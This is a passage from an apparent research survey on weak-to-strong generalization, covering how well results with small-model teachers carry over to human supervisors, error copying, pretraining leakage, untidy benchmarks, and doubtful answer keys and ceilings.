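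A random sample can miss rare cases. A type of question that makes up 0.1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 questions. If mistakes on such questions are serious, it's better to search for those questions and label them separately.

True labels can also show which errors the teacher makes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) adjusts training to the kinds of mistakes language models make when they mark names in text. Targeting specific errors raised test scores by 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset and did better than treating all errors alike. The best errors to target differed with the model that produced the labels, and finding them required a small set of true labels.

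### From small models to human supervisors

Most published gaps come from experiments that train larger models on small models' labels, but the original question was about people supervising models more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why the results might not carry over to human supervision, and both could make today's results look too good.

Future models may copy human errors more easily than today's student models copy their teachers' errors, because they learn from so much human writing. Today's students have no comparable practice at predicting smaller models, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this concern by putting the teacher's label in the prompt, which nearly eliminated the gain. They also propose checking the analogy with real people, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds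 supervise the strongest models.

Later evidence on how easily models imitate people is mixed. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B were not much better than the far smaller Qwen3-8B at passing for human users. On Reddit, however, the two large models' responses were among the closest in content to what the person had written. Content matters more here because copying a human label requires predicting the person's judgement, not their writing style.

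Bare labels may transfer fewer human misconceptions than full demonstrations would. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), models with 4 to 8 billion parameters learned common student misconceptions from worked steps but not from final answers alone, no matter how many examples they saw. This result is only mildly reassuring because the models were small and had already learned to solve the problems correctly.

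Students trained on human labels can also differ from students trained on model labels even when their scores are similar. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on labels from people and from language models. Classifiers trained on one GPT model's labels had almost the same ratio of false alarms to misses as those trained on human labels. But they made 11–30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Methods that rely on the student's confidence may therefore behave differently with human and model teachers, even if the teachers are equally accurate.

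*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes an experiment closer to the situation of interest, in which the model was better than people at the task. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task was to pick the man's. Five annotators were right on an estimated 60% of test pairs. The model was right on about 80%, both with correct labels and with labels it generated itself by searching for a consistent set. It did worse when the prompt contained human labels.

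This shows that human labels can fail to bring out an ability the model has, but it provides little evidence about error copying, because only 53.8% of the 48 human labels available for the prompt were correct and they therefore contained almost no information about the task. A better test would have non-experts label several thousand examples in a field where experts can provide the true labels. Researchers could then train one student on the non-experts' labels and another on labels from an equally accurate small model, and compare their gains and rates of error copying. The student trained on human labels might do better, since different people make different mistakes and a student may filter those out more easily than the consistent errors of a single model.

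Burns and colleagues also worry that the test tasks may have appeared in pretraining, at least indirectly. Simple science questions like those in SciQ are common on the internet. A future model might instead acquire superhuman skills through reinforcement learning, without ever reading an example of them, and such skills could be harder to draw out. They respond with the AlexNet experiment, in which students that had never seen image labels in pretraining still recovered roughly half of the gap. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But people recognise everyday objects easily, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels can draw out superhuman skills.

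*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) adds more recent support for the view that fine-tuning depends on what pretraining provided. It fine-tuned a model to match biological terms with their identifiers and tested it on 378 pairs it had not trained on. The model learned to match some of the 40 pairs for which it had shown traces of knowledge beforehand, and almost none of the other 338. However, identifiers are arbitrary, so they cannot be worked out from other facts. A skill such as checking a proof might generalise much better.

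*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that if weak labels steer the model towards the best behaviour in its pretraining data, the limit in many fields should be top human performance. The blog experiment is a partial counterexample, since the model did much better than the annotators. However, its pretraining data probably included many posts whose writers mentioned their gender, so it could learn from correct answers that the annotators didn't have. Tasks for which nobody has written down the right answer are a harder case, though the post allows that a model's general learning tendencies might produce some superhuman results there too.

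Benchmarks also tend to be tidier than the tasks they stand in for. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use either no labels or only labels for an easier task. They made the data less tidy in three ways:

- **Distracting features.** When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
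- **Unbalanced data.** When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, most methods were poor at telling malicious commands from safe ones. The exception was a classifier trained on a separate, easy task, which reached an AUC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.
- **Questions without a settled answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics.

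Canavan and colleagues note that the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong training resemble some of the methods they tested, but they didn't test weak-to-strong training itself. Their results are a reason to include such data in weak-to-strong experiments. They also warn that without true labels a method can fail silently, and its users may notice only when the consequences are severe.

### When the answer key or the ceiling is doubtful

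Real answer keys come from people or models, and mistakes in them can bias the PGR, as the earlier calculations showed. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, four people voted on which chatbot reply was better, and the majority choice became the reference answer. For the mathematics task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped decide which solutions counted as correct by checking their intermediate steps.

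Labels from a model can be mostly right and still too inaccurate to measure small differences. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini and paid human annotators agreed on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of their judgements of mathematical solutions in three datasets. Disagreement on 5–9% of answers is as large as many reported gains. If the student shares the judge's mistakes and the teacher doesn't, a measured gain of 5 points might not be real.

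Some labels are disputed rather than wrong. Nearly every classifier in the hate-speech experiment got a few of the same examples wrong, whether people or models had labelled its training data, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* attributes this to real ambiguity. Suppose experts are evenly split on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and the answer key records one expert's view of each. Even a model that is right on every other question would then have an expected score of only 95%. A ceiling of 93% would be 2 points below the highest expected score, although it is 7 points below 100%. If at least two experts label each test question, evaluators can report scores separately for the questions on which the experts agree.

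The ceiling has a similar problem, because it measures what one training recipe achieved with one set of labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that its label-free method matches training on correct labels on some tasks. But the comparison used only as many correct labels as fit into the model's prompt, which was 160 for chatbot replies. More labels or a better recipe might have raised the ceiling considerably.

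On tasks that people can't judge reliably, better training on human labels can't remove the limit that errors in those labels place on performance. A model that matched the experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes, and a model that was right where they were wrong would be scored as wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check later, such as forecasting events or writing programs that have thorough tests.
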